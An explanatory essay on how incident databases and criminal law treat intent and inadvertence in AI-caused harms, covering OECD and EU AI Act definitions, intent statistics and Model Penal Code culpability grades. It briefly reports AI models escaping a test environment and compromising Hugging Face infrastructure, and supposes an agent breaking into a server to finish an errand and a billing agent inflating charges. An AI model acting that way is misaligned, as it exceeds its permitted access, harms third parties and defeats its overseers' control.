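# Intent and harm in AI-caused incidents: how criminal law and safety engineering treat inadvertent failure

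## What is being asked when an AI-caused harm is called an accident?

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an artificial intelligence system leads to harm. The harm may be a death, a broken bone, an emptied bank account or a ruined reputation. Criminal lawyers and safety engineers have long-established but different ways of thinking about such events. Lawyers ask whether anybody deserves punishment, which for most crimes depends on what that person meant, knew or ignored. Engineers ask how the harm came about and what would have stopped it, even when nobody deserves punishment.

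The everyday word "accident" confuses these questions. Someone who calls a harm an accident may mean only that nobody wanted it, but often also means that nobody foresaw it or that nobody is to blame. A company can truthfully say it never wanted a customer hurt even if it had a test report in its files that predicted the injury.

### What counts as an incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, has a definition that European regulators try to follow. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew it up with the help of an OECD survey of more than thirty frameworks, standards and legal instruments. An AI incident, in their account, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four sorts of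 harm:

- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Their notes define the listed harms broadly. Health includes mental health, and property includes money and an organisation's reputation. Harm can also occur before deployment, as when a developer infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary material. The notes explicitly include "intentional or unintentional misuse" in "use", so a fraudster's deepfake and a hospital's faulty triage software fall into the same category.

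Perset and Aranda use "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly have led to harm but did not, including near misses. The OECD applies both definitions to world news every day. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort reported events into incidents, hazards and unrelated matters. Newspapers usually report the harm but can much less often report what executives knew beforehand, which is one practical reason to keep states of mind out of the definition.

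The AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI harms, uses a looser rule. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment "where an AI system is implicated". The definition says "alleged" because the editors record what public sources claim and do not adjudicate every fact. To decide whether a system is implicated, they apply a but-for test, asking whether this particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. If a company's AI project leaks staff records through ordinary weak access controls, the editors leave the event out because the AI played no part in it.

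An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the injury. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually does not qualify, because the safeguard worked. As for intent, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to include documented harm "whether accidental, negligent, malicious, or institutionally produced".

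The European Union's AI Act sets a higher threshold because meeting it triggers a legal duty to report. *Article 3*, as published by the European Commission, defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not depend on anyone's purpose or knowledge.

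However, the Act does not define "incident" on its own, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) supplies a definition that partly depends on intention. It defines an incident as a deviation in performance that nobody planned or programmed. Read strictly, this would exclude harm from a system that somebody built to cheat people and that works exactly as designed. That reading fits poorly with the Act's own list of harms, and the guidance is only a draft. The draft also limits reportable causes to cases in which people use a system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. This limit probably matters more in practice, and it depends on what a maker could have anticipated, regardless of what anyone intended.

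*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July that year. It adopts an "effects-based" definition, a label that also fairly describes the definitions used by the OECD, the database and the Act. These definitions differ on near misses and on how bad the harm must be, but none makes intent a condition.

In incident reporting, intent is a label applied afterwards. One scheme in the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies*, taken from the MIT AI Risk Repository, marks each case as intentional, unintentional or other. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's standard reporting form, which has 29 fields, seven of them compulsory. The compulsory fields include severity, type of harm, and how the AI system relates to the incident. "Human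 error" and "overreliance and intentional misuse" are only two of the options for that last field, so a reporter can complete the form without stating what anyone meant to do.

### Blame and prevention

A crime generally consists of an *actus reus*, the prohibited act, omission or result, and a *mens rea*, the state of mind that the crime requires. There are several grades of *mens rea*, of which purpose is the highest. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains that the law requires a *mens rea* because a conviction can take away people's liberty, so societies mostly reserve it for those who acted deliberately.

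A prosecutor and a safety engineer would ask different questions about one of the European Commission's examples, in which an AI system misreads a medical scan, a doctor relies on the reading, and the patient is harmed by the wrong treatment. The prosecutor would ask whether the doctor had reason to distrust the reading and whether the manufacturer knew that its system failed on similar scans. The engineer would ask why one wrong reading was enough to harm the patient, and whether a second reader or a low-confidence warning would have caught the error. The engineer would still have work to do if the prosecutor found nobody to charge, and convicting a reckless doctor would not stop the software from misreading scans.

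The AI Incident Database is modeled on aviation, where investigators study every crash for lessons. According to the database, this practice is part of the reason deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. The database's stated aim, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), is to make similar incidents less likely to recur.

Reporting laws fall somewhere between criminal law and safety engineering. The AI Act gives the provider of a high-risk system fifteen days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it, ten days if somebody has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of infrastructure. That is rarely enough time to establish an engineer's or a manager's state of mind, and the provider may file an incomplete report first. Filing a report is also not an admission of wrongdoing, and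 act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the European Commission says so about its reporting template for the most powerful general-purpose models. But the Commission lists "clear accountability" as well as early warning among the purposes of reporting. A provider must also tell the authorities before altering a system in any way that could spoil the evidence for a later study of the causes. Engineers need that evidence, and prosecutors could use it too.

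In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, models from the AI company OpenAI escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act made this event reportable. The duty to report applies even before anyone has determined whether a crime was committed.

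### Intent and harm as separate scales

Harm and intent can each occur without the other, so one set of labels in the AI Incident Database records them in separate fields, "Harm nearly missed?" and "Probable level of intent". Crossing the two fields gives four combinations, and Atherton and McGregor's examples happen to cover all four.

| | Harm occurred | No harm occurred |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody meant to cause harm** | *Intended harm:* a swindler uses a deepfake to cheat a victim out of money | *Attempt:* a victim of a voice-cloning scam is about to send money when a bank employee steps in |
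| **Nobody meant to cause harm** | *Unintended harm:* a legal drafting tool produces non-existent precedents, which a lawyer files in court | *Near miss:* a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power |

The OECD classifies cases in the left column of this table as incidents and those in the right column as hazards. The AI Incident Database accepts cases from all four cells. The AI Act requires actual, serious harm, so it covers only cases in the left column.

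Criminal lawyers care more about intent than about whether harm occurred. The voice-cloning swindler may well have committed a crime even though the bank employee saved the money, whereas the robot's near miss will seldom interest a prosecutor. An engineer would treat that near miss almost as seriously as an injury, because the machine had the same fault it would have had if someone had been hurt, and the injury was avoided only because a worker was within reach of the switch.

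### Unintended harm and inadvertent harm

The cell for unintended harm is the crudest of the four. Harm is unintended when no person meant to cause it, and inadvertent when, in addition, no responsible person knew that it was a serious risk. A good deal of unintended harm is not inadvertent, because a responsible person knew of the risk.

If the lawyer who cited non-existent precedents had no idea that AI tools fabricate cases, her false filing was inadvertent. If a colleague had warned her the week before and she filed the document unchecked because the deadline was an hour away, she still did not want false citations in her brief, but she knowingly took the risk. The two events look identical from the outside. In their guide for editors, Atherton and McGregor use a real case as a model for incident titles: an emergency bankruptcy motion by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that contained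 AI-generated legal errors. Such a title establishes the event and the AI's part in it, but not what the drafters knew, and they tell editors to keep their own interpretation of intent out of the description.

American courts faced the distinction long before generative AI. In *State v. Ford Motor Co.*, Indiana prosecutors charged the carmaker with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Ford Pinto killed three people. According to Just Security, the prosecutors argued that executives knew of the design flaw and disregarded it to save money. Nobody alleged that Ford wanted to harm its customers. The jury acquitted the company. In *People v. Knoller*, a California case, Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs that killed a neighbour in the hallway of her apartment building. She had not set them on anyone, but people had warned her repeatedly, the dogs had threatened people or animals or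 got out of control about thirty times before, and she admitted that she was not strong enough to hold them. The jury convicted her of second-degree murder, among other charges. The trial judge ordered a new trial on the murder count, and the dispute reached the California Supreme Court, which held that the necessary malice required awareness of endangering another person's life, but not a wish to kill.

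Many writers use "inadvertent" to mean "unintended". Just Security's guide does so when it contrasts people who act deliberately with those whose actions are "merely inadvertent or accidental". That contrast leaves out people like Knoller, who knew of a risk but did not intend the harm. Such cases matter most for AI companies, which test their products before release and so tend to know a fair amount about how those products fail.

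Inadvertent harm can still be somebody's fault. A person may be negligent precisely because they overlooked a danger that any careful person would have spotted.

### Whose mind?

A claim that nobody meant a harm has to cover everyone who might have meant it. For most AI systems, that includes at least the developer, who builds the system; the deployer, who puts it into service; and the user, who gives it tasks. With the misread scan, these would be the manufacturer, the hospital and the doctor. One company can fill all three roles, as OpenAI did when it tested its own models.

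The labels differ between sources. The AI Act's closest term for a developer is "provider", which covers anyone who markets a system under their own name, even if another firm built it. The Act's definition of "deployer" excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity. Atherton and McGregor count as a deployer anyone who selected, operated or intentionally used the system, including attackers. A teenager at home who fakes a video of a classmate is therefore a deployer in the database but not under the Act.

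An event can move from one row of the table to another depending on whose intent is examined. In the deepfake fraud, the user meant the harm, but the developer of the video tool very likely did not, and the tool may have worked as designed. The choice of whom to examine can also determine who is charged. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for holding the company criminally liable and charged the backup driver, who had been watching a streaming device.

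The MIT scheme lets a labeller record "AI", as well as "human", as the entity responsible for a risk. Criminal law has no equivalent category, because its doctrines presuppose a human agent behind the act. Just Security describes the result as an accountability gap, in which a system acting autonomously causes real harm to victims and there is "no obvious person to punish". Suppose a deployer sets up an AI agent in good faith, the developer has trained it to respect the law, and a user gives it a harmless errand, but the agent breaks into somebody's server because that is the quickest way to finish. No person sought the break-in, so the harm is unintended, however methodically the agent carried it out. Whether it was also inadvertent depends on what the developer had already seen the agent do in testing.

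## Were the AI incidents recorded so far intended?

About half the incidents in the MIT AI Incident Tracker, the largest labelled collection of AI incidents, are labelled "intentional", and that share rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The tracker uses a language model to classify entries in the AI Incident Database. Researchers who classified smaller samples of the same database by hand found mostly unintended harm. These results are less contradictory than they look, because the studies used different sets of incidents and different definitions of intent.

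### How a language model labels intent

The tracker covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* It gives each incident the MIT scheme's three causal labels. "Entity" is the main cause of the harm, and "timing" is whether the harm arose before or after deployment. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page defines "intent" as whether something is presented as an "expected or unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal".

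Because that definition depends on what was expected, an injury could count as intentional if a company foresaw it as a side effect and went ahead anyway, even if the company would rather have avoided it. The definition also doesn't specify whose goal is meant. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the scheme was designed to classify risks, meaning things that might go wrong. A hypothetical risk can leave the owner of the goal vague, but a real event usually involves several people with different goals.

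The tool described in Mylius's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) makes two calls to Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet for each incident. In one, the model summarises the news reports, identifies the harms, and assigns the causal labels and a risk type. In the other, it rates the severity of the harms from a bare list, because journalists' commentary had been skewing the ratings. The model also writes a short justification for every decision, so that a person can trace a bad label. Mylius's spot checks suggested that severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points in about a fifth of incidents.

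He gives no such error rate for intent. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports the closest equivalent, a pilot study in which two reviewers independently labelled ten incidents and then settled their differences. The researchers compared eight language models with the agreed answers. The causal labels were the easiest, and every model matched the agreed answers more closely than the two reviewers had matched each other. But the pilot included only ten intent labels, and the reviewers were told to use only the reports. It therefore tested whether a model reads a news story as a careful person would, and news stories seldom reveal what anyone knew beforehand.

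### The counts and their direction

For an earlier batch of 988 incidents, the AI Incident Database lists 560 as unintentional (57 percent), 416 as intentional (42 percent) and 12 as other. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now puts the intentional share of the whole collection at about half. If the earlier labels are unchanged, roughly 380 of the about 610 incidents added since would be intentional (a little over 60 percent). This is a rough estimate, because "about half" is imprecise and the model may have relabelled some of the older incidents.

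According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose each year between 2021 and 2025, as did the share caused mainly by a human rather than an AI. The share caused by a system's lack of capability or robustness fell. The initiative's text describes only the direction of these trends, and the yearly figures are in an interactive chart. Tools that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents.

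The number of capability failures can rise even as their share of incidents falls, because the total is growing fast. The AI Index, an annual statistical survey, counted 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to the security blog RockCyber. If capability failures had fallen from a hypothetical 40 percent of incidents to 30 percent, their number would still have risen from 93 to 109.

Fraud has grown faster than any other kind of incident. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), a TIME article based on the tracker, found that reports of malicious actors using AI had risen eightfold since 2022. Since 2023, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those involving autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. The trend continued in the 108 incidents that the database's editors added between November 2025 and January 2026. *AI Incident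 Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) calls impersonation for profit the largest and most repetitive thread among them. Deepfakes also became better and easier to make over this period (Booth, 2026), so some of the rise in intended harm comes from AI working well.

### Why people counting by hand found less intent

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has labelled incidents from the AI Incident Database under two schemes. The older one, shown on the database's *CSETv0* page, classes 72 of 100 incidents as accidents, 24 as unclear and only 4 as "deliberate or expected". Annotators chose "accident" when the harm arose because the system acted unexpectedly, and "deliberate or expected" when it acted roughly as at least one person responsible for it had expected. The label therefore records whether the system behaved as someone expected, and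 it puts cases where a person wanted the harm in the same category as cases where a person only foresaw it.

CSET's newer scheme has a narrower question, found in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*: "Was the AI intentionally developed or deployed to perform the harm?" If the answer is yes, annotators also record whether the harm was the expected one. The question fits a weapon or a "nudify" app, which turns photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. It fits less well when a criminal uses an ordinary chatbot to write phishing emails, because the accompanying definition, unlike the question, mentions only design.

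*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a later CSET study, deals better with the misuse of ordinary systems. It sorts a random sample of 200 incidents by how the harm came about. Three of its mechanisms are intentional: systems designed to harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional: AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a working system does damage because it does not suit its surroundings. AI failures occurred in 89 of the 200 incidents, more than any other mechanism, and Hoffmann concludes that most incidents were unintentional. In another 48 incidents, she could tell that the harm was intentional, but not whether someone had built a harmful tool or misused an ordinary one.

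Hoffmann acknowledges that her split is crude. She writes that intent is a spectrum and that many incidents result from negligence or even "reckless disregard of easily foreseeable harm". Judging such cases would require evidence of how developers and deployers made their decisions. Outsiders rarely have that evidence, so she counts borderline cases as unintentional unless something suggests otherwise. One of her examples is a Starbucks scheduling algorithm that saved the company money and left staff with erratic hours and pay. She thinks Starbucks probably did not want to cause hardship. That seems right, but a manager may still have predicted the hardship and accepted it.

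A British case raises the same doubt more strongly. A testing company used voice recognition to catch people who had sat an English test for somebody else. According to Hoffmann, the software flagged 97 percent of the recordings as suspicious, yet human reviewers declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas based on their list. She classes this as a failure of human oversight, and so as unintentional. But someone should have noticed, and may have noticed, that a 97 percent flag rate was a warning.

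An incident can be labeled intentional without anyone having committed a crime. Hoffmann's examples of harm by design include military targeting systems, which armed forces may lawfully use against enemy combatants.

### What the press leaves out

All these labels depend on what journalists chose to cover. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues warn in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026) that a raw incident count mixes together how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how often each use does harm. Their group includes staff of both the tracker and the database. News-based databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow and diffuse ones.

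Uneven news coverage can greatly distort the share of recorded incidents that were intended. Suppose that in one year AI systems were involved in 1,000 intended and 9,000 unintended harms, and that reporters covered 5 percent of the intended harms and 0.5 percent of the unintended ones. The database would then hold 50 intended incidents and 45 unintended ones, so most recorded harms would be intended even though 90 percent of all harms were unintended.

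The gap between recorded and actual incidents can be very wide. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US users had about 2.4 million conversations in 2024, and 4 million in 2025, in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a few of which covered many conversations. The estimate is rough because it extends OpenAI's published figures to every chatbot, but it suggests that a very common kind of harm, which the developers presumably did not want, rarely appears in the database. The number of conversations in which people sought help concerning suicide or self-harm roughly tripled over the same period, so the rate of bad responses fell although their number grew.

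Records also miss some intended harms, because attackers hide what they do and most failed attacks go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not determine whether cyberattacks or deepfake scams were becoming more harmful relative to people's exposure to them. On balance, though, reporting bias probably inflates the intentional share of recorded incidents. Hoffmann suspects that integration harm is underrepresented compared with human misuse, which has driven much of the recent public debate. Internal failures are also easy to keep quiet, and developers have "poor incentives" to share what they learn from them, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025).

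How incidents are counted also distorts the statistics. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families. Editors can record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. If they record it as one, it counts the same as a single celebrity-impersonation scam.

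The rising trend is slightly more reliable than the level, because a constant bias cannot produce a trend. But press interest in deepfakes has hardly been constant, and Atherton told TIME that growing media scrutiny explains part of the overall increase in incidents.

### Who answers for the harm

A report may make the harm clear without identifying anyone whose intent could be examined. The AI developer is unknown in more than a third of incidents since 2023, according to Booth. When a scam circulates on Facebook, reporters name Meta but seldom learn which tool the scammers used.

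Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied what happens after a harm becomes public. For all 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025, with 4,743 related reports, they recorded who built the system, who ran it and who was hurt. They then closely read the 48 incidents that editors had tagged as having a public response.

There is some evidence that incidents were less likely to draw a response when the developer or deployer was known. The same organisation, often a large technology company, had both developed and deployed the system in almost 45 percent of all incidents, but in only 33 percent of those with a response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4 percent of the database but 29 percent of those with a response. Four-fifths of these cases involved deepfakes, and the people responding were mostly victims, parents and legislators.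 After fake nudes of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, for example, parents organised, police investigated and lawmakers promised to create new offences. Of the 163 reports that editors had tagged as responses, only five were official statements by a developer or deployer that met the database's own definition of a response.

Forty-eight incidents are too few to generalise from with confidence, and Richards and colleagues stress that the database is not a representative sample. They also studied public accountability rather than legal guilt. Still, their finding suggests that people demand action more loudly when anonymous actors cause harm maliciously than when identifiable institutions fail. They found strikingly little response when governments harmed the public, even in cases of wrongful arrest.

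### One fraud and one arrest

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British design and engineering firm, joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Fortune (2024) reported that he had been suspicious at first, but he went on to send the fraudsters $25.6 million in 15 transfers.

The AI Incident Database labels this incident "intentional", which is right about the fraudsters. But it lists the responsible entity as "AI", while a copy on the database's test site lists "Human". Together, "AI" and "intentional" imply that the software intended to take the money. The pairing is common. In the batch of 988 incidents, 416 were labelled intentional and only 289 had an entity other than AI, so at least 127 of the intentional ones listed AI as the main cause.

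Wrongful arrests, by contrast, are usually labeled unintentional. Hoffmann counts at least eleven incidents in which faulty facial recognition led to a wrongful arrest, and treats them as AI failures and therefore unintentional. Some happened in Detroit, where police changed their use of the technology after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit, according to Richards and colleagues. An officer who acts on a false match intends to arrest the person in front of him, but does not intend to arrest an innocent person.

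Neither incident has a single correct label for everyone involved:

| Person examined | Did they aim at the harm? | What could make the harm more than inadvertent on their part |
|---|---|---|
| **Deepfake fraud** | | |
| Fraudster | Yes | Already intended |
| Maker of the deepfake tool | Probably not | Knowing that customers used it for impersonation fraud |
| Employee who sent the money | No | Still suspecting a fraud when he made the transfers |
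| **Wrongful arrest** | | |
| Maker of the facial recognition software | No | Test results showing frequent false matches |
| Arresting officer | No, only at arresting the right person | Signs that the match was wrong |
| Head of the police department | No | Earlier false arrests |

The last row matters most in a city with three false arrests. The first arrest may have surprised the department's leaders. But if they knew about the first two and had changed little by the third, they were knowingly taking a risk. An annotator working from news reports would probably still mark all three arrests "unintentional".

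## How does criminal law separate a bug from a crime?

A harmful fault in a product is usually a crime only if somebody had a guilty state of mind about it. American courts presume this requirement even when a statute doesn't mention it, and a leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morissette v. United States* (1952). Morissette, a scrap-iron collector, took three tons of practice-bomb casings that had been rusting in heaps for years on an Air Force bombing range in Michigan. He loaded them in broad daylight, sold them, and told investigators what he had done and that he had thought the casings were abandoned. The trial judge refused to let him argue this to the jury, because criminal intent was "presumed by his own act", and the jury convicted him of stealing government property.

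The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that the crime still required intent even though Congress had not mentioned it, and that the jury had to decide from all the evidence what Morissette had believed. His act looked exactly like theft, so whether it was a crime depended on his belief.

### The Model Penal Code and a test case

By Morissette's time, courts were using a confusing variety of terms for the guilty mind, including "felonious intent", "malice aforethought" and "wilfulness". In 1962 the American Law Institute, an association of judges, professors and lawyers, proposed four defined grades instead, in section 2.02 of its *Model Penal Code*. The Code is a template for legislatures and has no legal force of its own. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), a law review article, the Code has influenced American criminal law most through its rules on culpability.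 New Hampshire's statute *General Requirements of Culpability*, for example, enacts the four grades almost word for word. California and the federal government still use older terms in many of their statutes.

The required grade applies separately to each element of an offence: the conduct, the circumstances and the result. For example, a person can know that children are using a product (a circumstance) without knowing that it will hurt them (a result). If a statute names no grade, the Code requires at least recklessness, so negligence is enough only where the legislature has said so.

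An invented case shows how much depends on the grade of fault. A program that calculates drug doses is approved only for adults. Its code treats any body weight under 40 kilograms as a typing error and substitutes 40. A nurse uses it for a girl who weighs 18 kilograms, the program recommends more than twice the right dose, and the girl survives with lasting kidney damage. One woman owns the firm, wrote the program and makes every decision, which postpones the question of how a company can have a state of mind. Each version of the case has the same code, dose and injury, and differs only in what she wanted, knew, suspected or should have noticed.

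### Purpose and knowledge

A person acts *purposely* toward a result when it is her "conscious object" to cause it. If the maker wrote the 40-kilogram rule to injure children, she is guilty of aggravated assault under the Code, even if an innocent nurse gave the dose. If a pharmacist had caught the error in time, a prosecutor could still charge her with an attempt.

A person acts *knowingly* toward a result when she is aware that it is "practically certain" to follow, whether or not she wants it. Justice Kagan gave an example in *Borden v. United States* (2021), a U.S. Supreme Court case on whether a reckless assault counts as a "violent felony". A getaway driver sees a pedestrian in his path and drives on, knowing he will run the man over, though he would prefer a clear road. The official commentary in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Definitions of states of mind* calls the difference between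 intent and knowledge "narrow but nonetheless distinct".

Suppose the maker has usage records showing that a children's ward uses her program for every patient, and a doctor's report that doubled doses are bound to damage some of the children's kidneys. She would much rather nobody got hurt, but she keeps supplying the ward because withdrawing the program would cost her a sale. This is again likely to be aggravated assault, because the offence covers injuries caused knowingly as well as those caused purposely.

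Knowledge is a hard standard to apply to products with millions of users. Any large carmaker is practically certain that some people will die in its cars next year, but nobody prosecutes it for murder. The Code's definition of knowledge doesn't help much, because unlike the definitions of recklessness and negligence, it has no clause about whether the risk was justified. In practice, prosecutors look for something more specific, such as a known defect and an identifiable group it will hurt. Just Security's guide similarly concludes that awareness of "generalized risks" is unlikely to make an AI developer criminally liable.

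Acting recklessly rather than knowingly can reduce a prison sentence by years. Borden had pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a felon, which then carried a maximum of ten years. Three earlier convictions for violent felonies would have raised the sentence to at least fifteen. Because one of his three convictions was for a reckless assault, five justices agreed that the longer sentence did not apply. Three of them joined Kagan's opinion, and Justice Thomas reached the same result for different reasons.

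### Awareness of the risk

A person acts *recklessly* when she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and *negligently* when she "should be aware" of such a risk but isn't. In both cases the Code also requires a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved. Reckless and negligent acts can therefore be equally risky and equally bad, and differ only in whether the person was aware of the risk. *Culpability Defined*, a commentary on Guam's criminal code, describes negligence as "inadvertent risk-creation". On this scale, harm is inadvertent when everyone responsible was at most negligent.

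In the reckless version, two pharmacists have emailed the maker about strangely high doses for light patients. She reads the emails, realises that a child could be badly hurt, and keeps selling the program unchanged because the next release is only three months away. Under the Code, recklessly causing bodily injury is simple assault, a misdemeanour. It becomes aggravated assault if the injury is serious and the circumstances show extreme indifference to human life.

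The 40-kilogram rule may have been an innocent shortcut when she wrote it. But once she understood the emails, every further sale was a decision to take a known risk, which is how a bug can become a crime even if nobody changes the code.

A conviction would still be far from certain. The maker might argue that she never made the connection between light patients and children, or that the risk was justified because her program prevented far more overdoses in adults than it caused in children. The second argument would be much stronger if she had sent every hospital an urgent warning. Ford's acquittal in the Pinto case suggests that juries hesitate to call a business decision reckless, even after deaths. Two emails might also be too little warning. According to Just Security, a developer would be at real risk if it chose not to adopt feasible and widely recognised safeguards after repeated,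 credible warnings of specific and serious harm.

In the negligent version, the maker never thinks about children. She should have, because she sells to general hospitals with children's wards, and competing programs refuse any patient under 18. But under the Code she has probably committed no crime. Negligently injuring someone is an assault only if it involves a deadly weapon, and a dosing program is very unlikely to count as one. If the girl had died, the same oversight could have been negligent homicide, a felony.

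Federal courts are even more reluctant to punish negligence. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Elonis v. U.S.* (2015) concerned a man who posted violent lyrics on Facebook about his estranged wife, his former workplace and others. He testified that he was imitating the rapper Eminem. The trial judge told the jury to convict if a reasonable person would have foreseen that readers would take the posts as serious threats, and the prosecutor argued that "it doesn't matter what he thinks". The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because a "reasonable person" test belongs to civil liability, and a federal crime generally requires awareness of some wrongdoing.

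The majority did not decide whether recklessness would have been enough. Justice Alito thought it should be, since a reckless speaker is aware that others may read his words as a threat and "is not merely careless". In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Court held that the First Amendment requires at least recklessness in threat cases.

Many federal offences require more than recklessness. In a lawyers' analysis published on Mondaq, a hospital's AI agent is told to maximise income and obey the law, but starts inflating the hospital's bills to the government. Health care fraud requires someone to act "knowingly and willfully", and the hospital's staff at worst failed to notice the inflated bills. That failure may support a civil claim but isn't enough for the felony.

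### How bad does carelessness have to be?

Civil negligence is failing to take the care a reasonable person would take. Criminal negligence requires much more, or every fatal slip at work would be a crime. Open Casebook, a criminal law textbook, describes the extra requirement as "some kind of plus factor" and notes that courts have struggled to define it. The Code's "gross deviation" is one attempt. Jurors must judge how far the defendant fell short of reasonable care, and they can reasonably disagree.

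If the maker of the dosing program had tested it on low weights, but a colleague's typing error had hidden the fault in the results, the girl's family might win damages for careless testing. A prosecutor would probably not charge the maker, even if the girl had died. If no reasonable programmer would have found the fault, the family could not prove negligence, though some product liability rules might still let them recover damages.

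English law makes the same distinction in its offence of gross negligence manslaughter. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Gross Negligence Manslaughter* tells prosecutors to first prove that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, breached it and caused the death, much as in a civil claim. If they do, the jury then decides whether the negligence was gross enough to be criminal.

One English case suggests that failing to check for a danger can protect a defendant. Honey Rose, an optometrist, failed to examine the back of a boy's eyes properly in 2012, and he died months later of a condition that the examination would have revealed. A jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2017 because the risk of death had to be obvious from what she knew at the time, not from what she would have known if she had examined him properly. A software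 maker who carelessly skips a test could make a similar argument.

### Wilful blindness

The argument is much weaker if the maker avoided the test because she feared what it would show. The doctrine of wilful blindness lets a court treat such a person as if she knew. Its modern American definition comes from the Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), a civil patent case.

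Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a French company's fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything but its cosmetic features. The fryer it bought had no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patent problems but didn't tell him that the design was a copy, and he did not find the patent. The justices could think of no reason for hiding the copying except to prepare a claim of "plausible deniability".

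Drawing on criminal cases, the Court held that defendants are wilfully blind only if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take "deliberate actions" to avoid learning of it. The lower court had accepted deliberate indifference to a known risk, which the justices held was not enough. Someone who knows of a risk and does nothing to investigate it is reckless rather than wilfully blind.

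Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness, however blameworthy, is not knowledge, and that judges shouldn't widen a statute by analogy. He also pointed out that the majority apparently endorsed the doctrine for all federal crimes that require knowledge without hearing from criminal defence lawyers. He was probably right that the doctrine is often unnecessary, because jurors can't see into anyone's mind and often infer actual knowledge from conduct like Pentalpha's anyway.

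Suppose a hospital offers the dosing program's maker a spreadsheet of doses listed by patient age. She is almost sure it will show that children are getting doses, so she declines it and tells her staff to stop recording ages. A jury could find that she knew children were getting doses from her program, but that would not mean she knew they would be injured. Under the *Model Penal Code*, awareness of a high probability can count as knowledge of an existing fact, but a future result must be practically certain to count as known. She would most likely be treated as knowing about the use and reckless about the injury. If she had stopped recording ages only to save storage costs, she would not be wilfully blind.

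### Crimes without a guilty mind

Some offences require no guilty mind. *Morissette* traces them to the nineteenth century, when factories, faster traffic and mass-produced food meant that one careless business could injure many people. In 1849 a Connecticut court held that a tavernkeeper could be guilty of selling liquor to a habitual drunkard without knowing that he was one. Massachusetts courts soon took the same view of sellers of adulterated milk. The usual justification was that the seller could prevent the harm with reasonable care, and that the penalties were small and did little damage to the offender's reputation. Justice Jackson noted that these rulings had attracted misgivings and refused to extend them to theft.

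The Model Penal Code's drafters shared these misgivings about strict liability and largely confined it to "violations", which are minor offences that don't carry a prison sentence, and to statutes outside the Code whose wording clearly imposes it.

Medical products fall under one of the toughest such statutes, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. According to Mondaq, it imposes strict liability on responsible corporate officers for misdemeanour violations. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a national supermarket chain's president over rats in a Baltimore warehouse, even though he had delegated the cleaning. He was fined $250. An officer can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

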